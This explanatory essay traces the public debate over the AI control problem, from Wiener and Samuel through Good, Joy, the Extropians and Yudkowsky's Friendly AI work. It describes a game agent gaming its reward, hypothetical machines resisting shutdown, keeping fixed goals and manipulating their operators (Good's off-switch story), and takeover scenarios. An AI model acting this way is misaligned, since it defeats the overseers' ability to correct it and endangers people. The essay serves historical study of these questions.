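# Optimists and the alarmed: how the AI control problem was debated in public

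## What was the control problem, and what did people disagree about?

The control problem is the question of how to ensure that an artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than its makers does what they intend, and that people can still correct it when it does not. The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised it in the journal *Science* in 1960, and philosophers, programmers, economists and AI researchers have argued about it in public ever since. Some expected advanced AI to arrive smoothly and stay manageable, some expected humans to lose control of it, and some thought the problem too remote to deserve attention.

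The difficulty already appears in programs that are not very intelligent. In 2016 the research laboratory OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns to repeat those that earn a higher score. CoastRunners gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress round it, and the researchers assumed that a program with a high score would also finish the race. As OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes, the program instead found a lagoon where it steered in a circle, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players.

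The program worked correctly and raised the number that the researchers had chosen, but that number left out what they wanted. Researchers at the laboratory DeepMind call this specification gaming. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define it as behaviour that satisfies the literal statement of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They had collected around 60 cases. They also gave a reason to expect the problem to grow. Stating the goal exactly matters more as learning algorithms improve, because a strong algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weak one would miss.

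The boat example does not show a loss of control. OpenAI's researchers could watch the boat circle, stop the program and change the reward, and they thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented the trouble. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, considers machines that would be harder to stop. He argues that people can seldom specify their objectives completely and correctly, and that a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective would act in advance to secure it. It would acquire resources and defend itself against interference, because it could not reach its objective if someone switched it off. The machine would not need malice to do this, but it would need to plan well enough to foresee the interference, which the boat program could not do.

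### AGI, superintelligence and takeoff

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a system about as capable as a person across most intellectual tasks. The threshold is blurred because machines have overtaken people unevenly. The philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016), in *Don’t Worry about Superintelligence*, contrasts how easily computers mastered chess with the trouble robots have with practical tasks, such as finding their way round an unfamiliar kitchen to make coffee.

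The usual definition of a superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who described it in the late 1990s, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, so a computer that excels only at chess does not qualify.

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. The main argument that it could be short is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves the process that makes AI better, so that each gain helps produce the next. Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, traces the idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who observed in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that surpassed people at every such activity could therefore design a better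 machine, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Bostrom described the cycle for a general audience in Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009). An easily modifiable system makes a smarter version of itself, which does the same, and each round takes less time than the last, until radical superintelligence arrives within weeks or hours. He offered this as one type of scenario and allowed that the transition might instead be gradual and involve many systems. The rounds could speed up or peter out, depending on how much each improvement helps with the next.

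People call a takeoff hard or fast if it lasts days to months, and soft or slow if it lasts years or longer. "Foom" is forum slang for a hard takeoff in which one system rapidly outgrows everyone else. *AI takeoff*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, says a hard takeoff is widely believed to be more dangerous, because a system would gain power quickly and without human control. A later post, *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, complains that the terms conflate smoothness with timelines and have led people to waste a great deal of time arguing at cross purposes. Progress can be steep and come soon even without a sudden jump.

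### Several disagreements under one name

In this debate, optimists expect people to build very capable AI and expect it to remain manageable or turn out well. The alarmed think people will probably lose control of it unless someone solves the control problem first. Sceptics doubt that such AI is possible or near, and so doubt that the problem needs attention now. These labels combine five questions that people can answer separately: whether such AI will come, when, how fast the final stage of development will go, whether its goals will be good by default, and whether people can correct mistakes.

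People made their most confident statements about when superhuman AI would arrive. In an early paper, Bostrom made a case for its arrival within the first third of the 21st century, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil named 2045 as the year of the "singularity", his word for a transformation of that kind. Burden relates that the astronomer Martin Rees placed such forecasters at or beyond the "visionary fringe". In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) collected the sceptics' arguments in order to rebut them. A common one is that superintelligence is hundreds or thousands of years away, so work on its dangers wastes resources. They answer that safety methods may take even longer to develop than the machines. That is a fair reply to anyone who argues from the date alone, but it assumes that useful work can begin early. The computer scientist Michael Littman, whom they quote, denied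 this, and his objection would hold even if the machines were fairly close. He said that proposing safety mechanisms before anyone understands AGI was like engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars.

A near date for AGI also doesn't imply a fast takeoff. Ajeya Cotra, who writes on AI forecasting, separates the two in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*. She imagines that in 2028 an AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year. On the fast view, AI becomes unfathomably superhuman within months, then develops in months, weeks or days what would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, machines must first automate the physical side of making AI as well, and the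 world becomes unrecognisable over a few years. Cotra suspects that most people who worry little about catastrophe hold neither view, and expect research to speed up modestly or just continue at its present pace. She thinks many of them now expect AGI within ten years or less. This is her impression, not a survey finding, but it shows how someone can agree with the alarmed about when AGI will come and still find their alarm baffling.

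The question about goals is whether intelligence brings good intentions with it. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, wrote in 1998 that intelligent machines would learn people's skills and share their goals and values, as children do. According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, nobody can count on this, because nearly any level of intelligence can in principle go with nearly any final goal. If the thesis is right, we can't infer that a machine will be kind from the fact that it is very clever, but it remains open which goals real engineers are likely to produce. Agar grants that if a superintelligence formed the goal of exterminating humanity, people could probably do little to stop it, but he denies that this makes such a goal likely. In his view, machines will acquire the ability to plan and act in the world by small steps, and the same research that creates the control problem will solve it.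 He compares the problem to that of making longer-lasting car batteries, which nobody has solved but which engineers can reasonably expect to solve. Most of his argument depends on this comparison, which the alarmed would reject because a battery does not resist its designers.

If a machine's goals came out wrong, people would need to correct it. Researchers call a machine corrigible if its overseers can do this easily, but attempts to design one ran into a problem, which Burden summarises. The designers of a goal-seeking machine with a shutdown button must decide how much value it should place on being off. If the value is too low, the machine has reason to resist shutdown, and if it is too high, the machine has reason to make its overseers press the button. A value that leaves the machine indifferent encourages it to take large risks.

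Russell's proposed solution is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want. For example, a robot might think an action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to its owner. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Letting the owner decide is worth 5 on average, provided that the owner allows the good action and stops the bad one, so the robot does best to leave its off switch working. This advantage disappears once the robot is certain of its owner's wishes, and it shrinks if the owner judges badly.

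*Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* reports an interview with Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, who put the chance that AI systems will be safe without additional intervention at 90 percent. He also expected correction to work, but through a different process, in which development would be fairly gradual and researchers would fix safety problems as they came up. While Russell's robot has to accept correction itself, Shah's argument allows a particular system to fail, so long as the failure is small and its successors are better. The argument depends on gradual development, because a takeoff of a few days would leave no time for repairs.

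Typical answers to the five questions look like this, though few people hold a whole column.

| Question | The alarmed | Optimists | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will such AI come? | Yes, unless something stops it | Yes | No, or not by any known route |
| When? | Perhaps before safety methods are ready | Anywhere from a few years to many decades | Centuries away, or too uncertain to plan for |
| How fast is the last stretch? | Often days to months | Fast and welcome for some, gradual for others | Little or no takeoff |
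| Are its goals good by default? | No | Yes, or good enough with ordinary care | Too early to ask |
| Can people correct mistakes? | Perhaps not once it outstrips them | Yes, as they arise | Yes, with plenty of time to learn |

The optimists' column is the least consistent. To be alarmed, a person must believe that such AI will come, that its goals may well be bad and that correction may fail, but rejecting any one of these beliefs is enough to be calm. Kurzweil predicted 20,000 years' worth of technological progress within the 21st century and looked forward to it. The people Cotra describes are calm because they expect nothing of the kind, so they would have no reason for calm if Kurzweil were right about the speed of change. If they are right, most of the progress he hoped for will not happen.

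Whether a researcher counts as an optimist also depends on whom they are compared with. *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (Bergal, 2020) lists five interviewees as relatively optimistic about safety: Ernest Davis, Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave and Robin Hanson. Yet Shah's estimate of a 90 percent chance that AI would be safe without extra effort leaves a 10 percent chance that it would not, which is too high a risk for an airliner to be allowed to fly.

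### Three senses of polarisation

A debate can polarise in three ways, and each requires different evidence. First, positions can move apart. For example, two people who once put the chance of losing control of AI at 30 and 50 percent might later put it at 5 and 90 percent. Showing this requires dated estimates from the same people or from comparable groups.

People can also sort into camps without changing their estimates much. Their answers to separate questions start to line up, so that knowing when someone expects AGI helps predict their view of machine goals, and people in each camp mostly read each other's work and collaborate with each other. Political scientists call hostility between camps affective polarisation. It includes distrust, ridicule and talk of bad motives, and it can rise while estimates stay the same or even converge.

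Labels are easy to find in this literature. Agar calls Yudkowsky a "doomsayer", while Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy classify their opponents' doubts by "the type of mistaken thinking involved". Such language may be a sign of opposing camps, and perhaps of some ill feeling, but it isn't evidence that anyone changed their estimate.

### Where the arguments took place

- *Science* is an American research journal founded in 1880. It carried Wiener's article on 6 May 1960, the date that *Timeline of AI safety* gives.
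- The Extropians list, an email list from 1991 onward, drew transhumanists, people who hoped to overcome human limits such as ageing through technology.
- Edge, a website that the literary agent John Brockman opened in 1996, put a yearly question to scientists and writers until 2018.
- SL4 was an email list of the early 2000s on superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, ran it. He had co-founded the non-profit Singularity Institute in 2000 and worked on "Friendly AI", his term for a superintelligence designed so that its goals are good for humans.
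- Overcoming Bias is a blog that the economist Robin Hanson started in November 2006 and where Yudkowsky also posted.
- LessWrong is a public forum that opened in 2009, with Yudkowsky's posts from Overcoming Bias as its seed material.
- Social media, chiefly Twitter and Facebook, took a growing share of the argument from the mid-2010s.

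## How did the first public arguments over machine control go?

Norbert Wiener of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. On 27 December 1959 he lectured in Chicago to a committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. *Science* published a version of the lecture in May 1960, and in September it published a refutation by Arthur Samuel of IBM. Wiener had based much of his case on programs like the checkers program Samuel had written.

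### Wiener's argument

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Wiener argued that machines could go beyond some of their designers' limitations, and that this could make them dangerous even if they were no more intelligent than people. He rejected the common reassurance that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change what it does.

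Wiener began with checkers. The simplest game-playing machine gives fixed numerical weights to such things as captured pieces and mobility, then plays the move with the highest total. A learning machine periodically reviews its past games and works out which weights would have corresponded best to winning. It then plays with the new weights, and tricks that used to beat it may no longer work. After 10 to 20 hours of this, the checkers machines could beat the person who had programmed them, although they were still clumsy in the endgame. Wiener concluded that they had escaped the "completely effective control" of their makers.

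That conclusion is too strong to draw from checkers. The programmer could not foresee the machine's moves, but he could switch it off, and all it did was play to win. To argue that unpredictable machines were dangerous, Wiener also needed a premise about speed. He granted that people might eventually understand any machine they built, but the understanding could come long after the machine had finished its task. An off switch is of little use if the operator doesn't know when to press it. Wiener compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because his body does not tell him what position it is in.

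Wiener's best-known illustration is the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which a boy enchants a broom to carry water while his master is away and is about to drown when the master returns. Wiener wrote that if the boy had needed to look up the counter-spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it. A more ordinary case is a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Six months is a long time even by human standards, so the owner's problem is late information rather than the machine's speed.

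The third step in the argument was that the factory also did exactly what its owner had asked. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man uses a magic talisman to wish for £200, and receives it as consolation money for his son's death in a factory accident. Wiener's military example works the same way. He expected people to use learning machines to decide when to launch a nuclear attack. Such a machine would have to learn from war games, because enough real nuclear wars to train it would probably have wiped out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might well find a policy that won "a nominal victory on points" and sacrificed national survival. Wiener warned that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really desire, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

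Wiener had held this view for at least a decade. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* describes an article he drafted for the *New York Times* in 1949, predicting that machines would do what people asked, "and not what we ought to ask them to do". The editor wanted him to combine two drafts, but he declined, and the newspaper did not run it.

### Samuel's refutation

Samuel replied that a machine is not a genie and has no will. Apart from the occasional malfunction, he wrote, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions the machine seems to have are its programmer's, or subsidiary ones it derives from them by following the programmer's rules. Anyone who believes otherwise, he wrote, must either believe in magic or think that the human will is an illusion.

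Samuel was right about where a machine's behaviour comes from. But Wiener's argument depends only on people failing to foresee that behaviour or to stop it in time. A programmer can write a procedure for finding good weights without knowing which weights it will find. Samuel's description also fits the war-game machine, which has no will and whose strategy follows from the goal and rules its programmers gave it. The country is still destroyed, because the programmers stated the goal badly. OpenAI's boat-racing program later failed in the same way, though harmlessly.

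His reply is stronger against another part of Wiener's article. Wiener compared intelligent machines to the clever Greek slaves who must often have dominated their Roman masters, and wrote that complete subservience and complete intelligence "do not go together". He also took seriously the Victorian writer Samuel Butler's prediction that machines would come to rule mankind. But a slave has his own aims, and Wiener did not explain how a machine would acquire any. At least some of the press coverage was about machines taking over. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* shows a 1960 newspaper page headed "IBM Experts Say Electronic Brains Offer No Threat To Taking Over Man's World".

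Samuel held to his position in *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), an article for social scientists that called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Two years later he explained his view to *Fortune* magazine, which reported it at length in *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964). By then the checkers program beat Samuel consistently. He said this did not make it superior, since it used only techniques that people could know. He said it won because its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. Samuel meant to play down the machine's abilities, but Wiener was worried about machines that could do years of human analysis in seconds.

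Samuel also expected that some programs would change their own rules and that some would even design more powerful machines. He thought people would stay in control because they would first have to show the machines how to do these things, which would require understanding intelligence better than they did. He acknowledged one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that could act independently of people. He guessed that building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. If the odds improved, it would be because people understood thinking better, and their ability to control such a machine would grow with that understanding.

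Later developments broke that link between building and understanding. Burck described the Perceptron, an early machine whose connections grew stronger when it responded correctly. Engineers eventually trained far larger neural networks, which acquired abilities nobody had known how to program. Their makers understood the training procedure much better than what the networks had learned.

Burck's article also contains a better answer to Wiener than Samuel's. David Johnson and Arthur Kobler had warned in *Science* that military computers might react so quickly that the people nominally in charge would have no time to judge. Burck replied that experts were already studying the problem, and that a company which handed its judgement over to a machine would lose out to smarter competitors. Some computer specialists complained that Johnson and Kobler assumed computer owners to be "vastly stupid"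 or bent on self-destruction. Burck's reply does address Wiener's point, because it gives a reason to think people will notice a bad result and correct it. That reasoning works for the bottle factory, whose failure would teach other factory owners a lesson, but not for nuclear war, because the first mistake might leave nobody to learn from it.

The psychologist Ulric Neisser, whom Burck also quoted, agreed with Samuel that machines didn't think as people do, but drew the opposite conclusion and worried about them for that reason. If they did think as people do, he said, there would be no more reason to fear them than to fear people. We expect a human official to do the right thing even in circumstances nobody planned for, while a computer could be relied on only in situations its programmer had anticipated.

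### Whether either man moved

Wiener gave one of his last interviews in February 1964, a few weeks before he died. In U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* he repeated the war-game argument and called the attempt to program nuclear war by artificial criteria of success "top-level foolishness". He said there were no experts in nuclear war because nobody had experience of one. He put less weight on machines dominating their makers, and called talk of robots taking over the earth science fiction, unless people got into the habit of leaving everything to "Tin Mike", his nickname for the machine. He doubted that machines would learn more than people for a long time, if ever. He saw the danger as intellectual laziness, and said that letting machines become smarter than people would be "suicide" rather than assassination.

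Wiener's position was closer to Samuel's than either man seems to have noticed. In March 1981, Samuel sent the mathematician P. R. Masani comments on a paper Wiener had written in the early 1950s (Samuel, 1981). He praised it as level-headed and contrasted it with the 1960 article, in which he saw an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". In the early paper, Wiener had written that machines had no independent will and that their dangers were those of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel considered this still valid. Yet a badly written rule for victory in a war game and an order for endless bottles are also human shortcomings built into machines.

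Samuel had changed his mind about what computers could do, or at least about how soon, and now expected them to take over many tasks that Wiener had thought beyond them. His opinion of the danger was the same as in 1960. He wrote that Wiener's fears had turned out "largely unjustified", because computers had done so much good, and that Wiener's followers were "flaying the computer for man's failings". Computers had done good, but that is weak evidence against Wiener's argument. As Samuel himself noted, people had used them mainly to store and process information. Such uses gave few chances to find out what happens when a learning machine pursues a badly stated goal and nobody can interrupt it. Of the three kinds of polarisation, only hostility is visible here, as Samuel's opinion of Wiener had got worse.

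### Good's condition

Samuel had conceded that machines would design better machines, and I. J. Good described what would follow in a chapter of *The Scientist Speculates* (1962). He suggested starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. For many times the money, people could then build one with the intelligence of a baby, and for a little more, one with that of "the baby Newton". They could educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good predicted that science would then develop explosively.

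Good's better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), adds a condition: the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good was hopeful about such a machine, and opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building one early. But the condition is circular if people have no other safeguard, because they could rely on the machine's advice about controlling it only if it were already under control or happened to be well disposed.

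By 1970 Good had also stopped trusting the off switch. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments on the forum LessWrong, quotes his account of how a machine might disable the switch by giving advice. The machine recommends that its operators be well-paid older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it replaces them with robots. It has its critics ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people must watch the "motivation" of machines, as they do with politicians. His story describes how a machine could escape its makers' control, which Wiener's comparison with slaves had left vague. It does not explain why the machine would want to stay switched on. Russell's argument that a machine must stay on to reach its objective provides a reason, and it does not require the machine to have a will in Samuel's sense.

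The timeline omits both Wiener's article and Samuel's reply. When a reader objected that it left out the sceptics, its compiler asked who had criticised such ideas before 1993. Samuel had criticised them in *Science*. Another LessWrong post, *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, notes how strongly the 1960 article overlaps with the forum's discussions.

### Joy's call to give up some technologies

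If people cannot be sure of controlling a technology, they might decide not to develop it. In 1964 a magazine asked Wiener whether it was too late to halt automation. He answered that knowledge is irreversible, as Adam and Eve discovered, but that people can hold back from using it. He said they need not use a new weapon as soon as they have made one. The magazine put a similar question to Robert Fano, an MIT engineer directing the construction of a very large shared computer system. Fano said that trying to stop such things was like trying to prevent a river from flowing to the sea, and that people could only build dams to control the flow.

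Bill Joy reopened the question in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which *Wired* published in April 2000. Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer company, so readers could not easily dismiss him as an enemy of technology. He worried that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules) might all produce things that copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a self-replicating organism or machine can multiply beyond anyone's control, and a small group might make one without the rare materials and large factories that nuclear weapons require. Joy expected computers powerful enough for human-level intelligence by about 2030. He proposed relinquishment, which meant giving up development of the most dangerous technologies and the pursuit of some of the knowledge behind them. He cited the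 United States' decision to give up biological weapons as a precedent.

On machine control, Joy quoted a passage that he had found in a book by Ray Kurzweil and that turned out to be by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. It describes people drifting into such dependence on machines that they have no practical choice but to accept the machines' decisions, even though the machines never seize power and people never decide to hand it over. This is Wiener's "Tin Mike" again, and Samuel's point that machines have no will does not answer it.

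Kurzweil, who like the Extropians looked forward to a singularity, replied to Joy in *Promise and Peril*. He agreed that the technologies were coming and could be catastrophic, but he disputed the remedy of giving up whole fields. He argued that this would require totalitarian governments, deprive sick people of cures, and leave the work to continue underground among the least responsible practitioners. He supported narrower bans, for instance on self-replicating devices that could survive in the natural environment. He also pointed to computer viruses, which replicate and do damage, but which defensive software had kept to a tolerable level. The comparison is reasonable for nanotechnology, but it helps little with the control problem, because a computer virus can't outthink the people trying to remove it. Kurzweil acknowledged this difficulty in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he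 wrote that no purely technical strategy would hold against a greater intelligence.

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and the social theorist Paul Duguid disputed the forecast that Kurzweil had accepted. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, they accused Joy of ignoring the society that shapes technology. Genetic engineering, for example, had seemed unstoppable until public opposition to modified food slowed it down. Self-replicating nanotechnology was still mostly an idea. They thought robots lacked the social life through which people learn to speak and acquire common sense, and would not threaten society until they could do things like take part in a debate or a committee meeting.

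Brown and Duguid were right about public opposition, and Joy's essay was an example of the social response they described. But opposition to genetically modified food grew while the technology was still spreading slowly and regulators could restrict it. That makes it a poor guide to a hard takeoff, which would leave the public little time to react. Their claim about robots holds up less well, since language models have learned to debate from text, without any social life. Brown and Duguid gave reasons to doubt that Joy's machines would arrive soon, but they offered no method for correcting one that did.

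## How did enthusiasts for superintelligence come to split?

In the 1990s, many of the people who took superintelligence most seriously looked forward to it. They met on the Extropians list, whose members *a double feature on the extropians* describes as "techno-optimist transhumanist libertarians". Members included the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, Kurzweil, Bostrom, Hanson and Yudkowsky. Some later became leading advocates of the view that superintelligence is dangerous, while others remained as hopeful as before.

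*An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* reports about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 people over roughly eight years. The earliest messages are missing because the list once admitted only paying members and nobody archived what they wrote. Yudkowsky was appalled when he learned this, as *Re: Nextropians* (1999) shows. The surviving messages therefore show what members believed from the mid-1990s onward, but not how they came to believe it.

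Many members hoped to become superintelligent themselves. They discussed drugs and implants that would sharpen the mind, and "uploading" (copying a person's mind into a computer). Someone who pictures superintelligence as an enhanced person has little reason to ask whether it will share human values.

Yudkowsky thought his fellow Extropians talked too much. In November 1996, as a teenager, he wrote to someone who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune* magazine. He said in *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning* (1996) that technologies for raising intelligence would be far more powerful. He added that several Extropians had proposed getting in touch but none had, because "the concept of actually DOING something is apparently foreign to these people".

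### The symposium of 1998

The fullest record of what members expected is a symposium that Hanson organised on the ideas of Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction novelist. Vinge had predicted in 1993 that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He thought Good had described the intelligence explosion but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, he wrote that the kind of machine Good described would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. According to Hanson's introduction to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, 34 people were invited to comment and 13 did. Vinge replied, and anyone on the Extropians list could then join in for two weeks in September 1998.

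According to Vinge, the commentators most often criticised his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. Hanson thought people could understand a good deal about minds more capable than their own. Bostrom pointed out that if nobody could know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody would have a reason to try to make it go well.

The commentators also disagreed with Vinge about speed, which mattered more to the later split. Max More, a philosopher who had helped to found the Extropian movement, expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He was sure that human-level AI would come but doubted that superintelligence would quickly follow. He pointed out that people already have human-level intelligence, and cognitive scientists had not managed to use it to produce a higher level. He also argued that even a superintelligence would need money, experiments and people's cooperation,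 so it would have to work largely at the pace of slower organisations.

Yudkowsky called this the best objection anyone had raised. In *Singularity Analysis* (1998), he replied that a machine with human-level understanding would still have a computer's speed and accuracy, and so would not be at human level. He imagined the chess champion Garry Kasparov joined to Deep Blue, the computer that had beaten him. Kasparov could wonder how to get his queen to a certain square and, a fraction of a second later, have examined a million moves. A machine with the same advantage at programming could rewrite itself better than its makers had written it. Yudkowsky allowed that More might be right, because all humans have roughly the same intelligence and that level might be a bottleneck for any mind. But he thought a machine could be stuck there for ten years at most.

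Vinge also expected a fast transition, though he hoped for a slow one because it would be much safer. He most feared a hard takeoff during an arms race, with two countries taking bigger and bigger risks in the final hours. He was also wary of how much he liked Yudkowsky's contribution, which argued that the singularity was good and nearly inevitable. He observed that many successful ideologies had made the same two claims, whether or not they were true.

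### Why Yudkowsky wanted to hurry

During the discussion, Yudkowsky told the list that he could build a machine of superhuman scientific ability within five years if he had computing power equal to a human brain's and a project like the Manhattan Project. He expected the singularity to follow between an hour and a year later. Ten years after the discussion, he wrote a series of posts about how wrong he had been. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he described his strategy from 1996 to 2000 as getting "a superintelligence, any superintelligence, as fast as possible".

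Eliezer Yudkowsky's early enthusiasm for superintelligence is usually explained by his assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. His 1998 *Singularity Analysis* gives a more exact version. In it, he considered it moderately probable that a superintelligence would become certain that all goals have zero value, and would then stop acting. He wrote that he didn't worry about this because it made no difference to where he should put his efforts. He seems to have seen no reason to delay, because a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover and do anything truly worth doing, and if nothing was worth doing, it didn't matter what people built.

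This reasoning leaves out the possibility that a machine carries on with whatever it was doing and never discovers the true purpose of life. It also assumes that a mind will want to do what it knows is right. Even if there are moral facts, a machine could know them all and be indifferent to them.

Yudkowsky soon began to gather people who would act. In April 1999 a separate email list opened for "Singularitarians". Its announcement, *LIST: Singularitarians*, made "dedication to the Singularity" a qualification for joining, though the list would relax its standards for millionaires because members had more brains than money. The list separated enthusiasts by whether they wanted to work for the singularity or discuss it, not by whether they were hopeful or worried. In *The Plan to Singularity*, which dates from about 2000, Yudkowsky said he intended to spend his life making the singularity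 happen.

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. Many years later, the institute described its founding aim as reaching smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that a greater intelligence would also be more moral. In its early tax filings, however, it gave its mission as creating "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The two descriptions are compatible because Yudkowsky at first treated friendliness as an addition to the plan, not a reason to slow it down.

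### *Creating Friendly AI*

On 15 June 2001 the institute published an almost book-length design for such a machine, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001). Yudkowsky considered AIs that might quickly improve far beyond the human level. He ruled out any safety measure that depended on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because such a measure would fail once the AI became clever enough. He also assumed that people could not restrain such a machine by force, so its safety would have to come from its goals.

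In one objection, people ask an AI to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. To get more computing power, the AI converts the whole solar system into computers, exterminating humanity in the process. Yudkowsky answered that the story is shocking only because everyone who hears it knows that the AI has behaved badly. In his view, people make that judgement with complicated mental machinery, and the problem might disappear if engineers could build an AI that fully understood that machinery.

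This answer is incomplete, because an AI could understand why people object to its plan without sharing their objection. Yudkowsky knew that friendliness would require deliberate design, and he devoted much of the document to how an AI's goals should be structured. But he was confident that somebody could design a friendly AI. He also opposed slowing down. His table of contents lists possible policies, with minus signs beside regulation and beside relinquishment, the remedy Joy had proposed the year before.

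The document did not yet divide the enthusiasts. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who was building his own AI, called it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in years. The nanotechnologist Eric Drexler also praised it.

### The argument that changed his mind

By his own account, Yudkowsky changed course late in 2002, after he began to think of intelligence as a process instead of a kind of mind. Natural selection produces eyes and wings without a mind, while a human engineer produces bridges by thinking ahead. In a science-fiction story Yudkowsky was trying to write, a physical effect made a particular outcome happen without any thought. All three steered events into a narrow range of outcomes that would otherwise have been very unlikely. He called anything that did this an optimisation process.

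A machine can choose its actions using two parts. One is a model of the world, which predicts the outcome of each possible action. The other is a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score. The machine takes the action whose predicted outcome scores highest. Making the machine more intelligent improves its predictions and its search for good plans, but it doesn't change which outcomes score highly. If an engineer replaced the utility function with one that counted paperclips, the machine would be just as intelligent and would use that intelligence to make paperclips.

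A very intelligent machine with the goal of making paperclips would keep that goal, though it is natural to expect its intelligence to lead it to a less pointless one. It would evaluate a change of goal like any other choice, by predicting the result and scoring it with its current utility function. Changing the goal would lead to fewer paperclips, so it would score lower than keeping it.

Yudkowsky then reexamined the AI he had designed in 1997. He concluded that it would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use. This makes sense for a machine still looking for the right goal, because it would gather resources that could serve any goal and have no reason to leave people the ones they live on.

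The Extropians had already heard the claim that intelligence does not imply good goals. Bostrom had made it at the 1998 symposium, where he wrote that a superintelligence might see its only purpose as turning the matter of the universe into park benches. He thought it was a mistake to expect a sufficiently intelligent being to rebel and choose a worthier purpose. Yet he was fairly calm about this at the time, because he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build such a machine and thought a superintelligence would have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake.

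Yudkowsky's alarm also depended on the premise that well-meaning people were very likely to build an unsafe AI by mistake. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he argued that safe designs are a tiny fraction of the possible ones. When he told other AI developers this, they said he couldn't know that their designs would fail, and he compared them to people who ask how anyone can be sure they won't win the lottery. The comparison is too harsh, because a lottery draws its numbers at random, while engineers aim for the result they want and test their work along the way. His argument needs a reason why aiming and testing would fail, such as a machine becoming too powerful to correct before anyone notices its faults.

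Some readers of Yudkowsky's 2008 posts questioned his model of intelligence. One objected that his own mind did not work by maximising a utility function, and another expected the first real AIs to be piles of improvised tricks that would make mistakes as people do. Yudkowsky agreed that human minds were not tidy maximisers. If AIs are similarly untidy, their goals may change as they learn, which weakens the argument that a machine would protect its goals. But changing goals have no particular tendency to drift towards kindness, so this does not restore the assumption he had started with.

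### How he resisted it, and how far to trust his account

Yudkowsky blamed his slowness on a series of small concessions. At first he described Friendly AI as a contingency plan for "the unlikely event that life turns out to be meaningless". This let him admit a 10 percent chance that he had been wrong, and later a 20 percent chance, without having to start again. After each concession he found new arguments for roughly the same plan. He dropped a 1999 proposal for a huge open-source project, but he still wanted the institute to start programming as soon as it could afford to.

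He gave other reasons too. People who wanted to build AGI lost status if they admitted they weren't ready to write code, and he had absorbed this attitude himself. He also found it easier to fear that a rival would succeed first than that his own project would kill everyone. Although he knew he could die, he had never really believed that the future as a whole could be lost. Once he believed it, he decided he had to stop until he knew how to build the machine safely.

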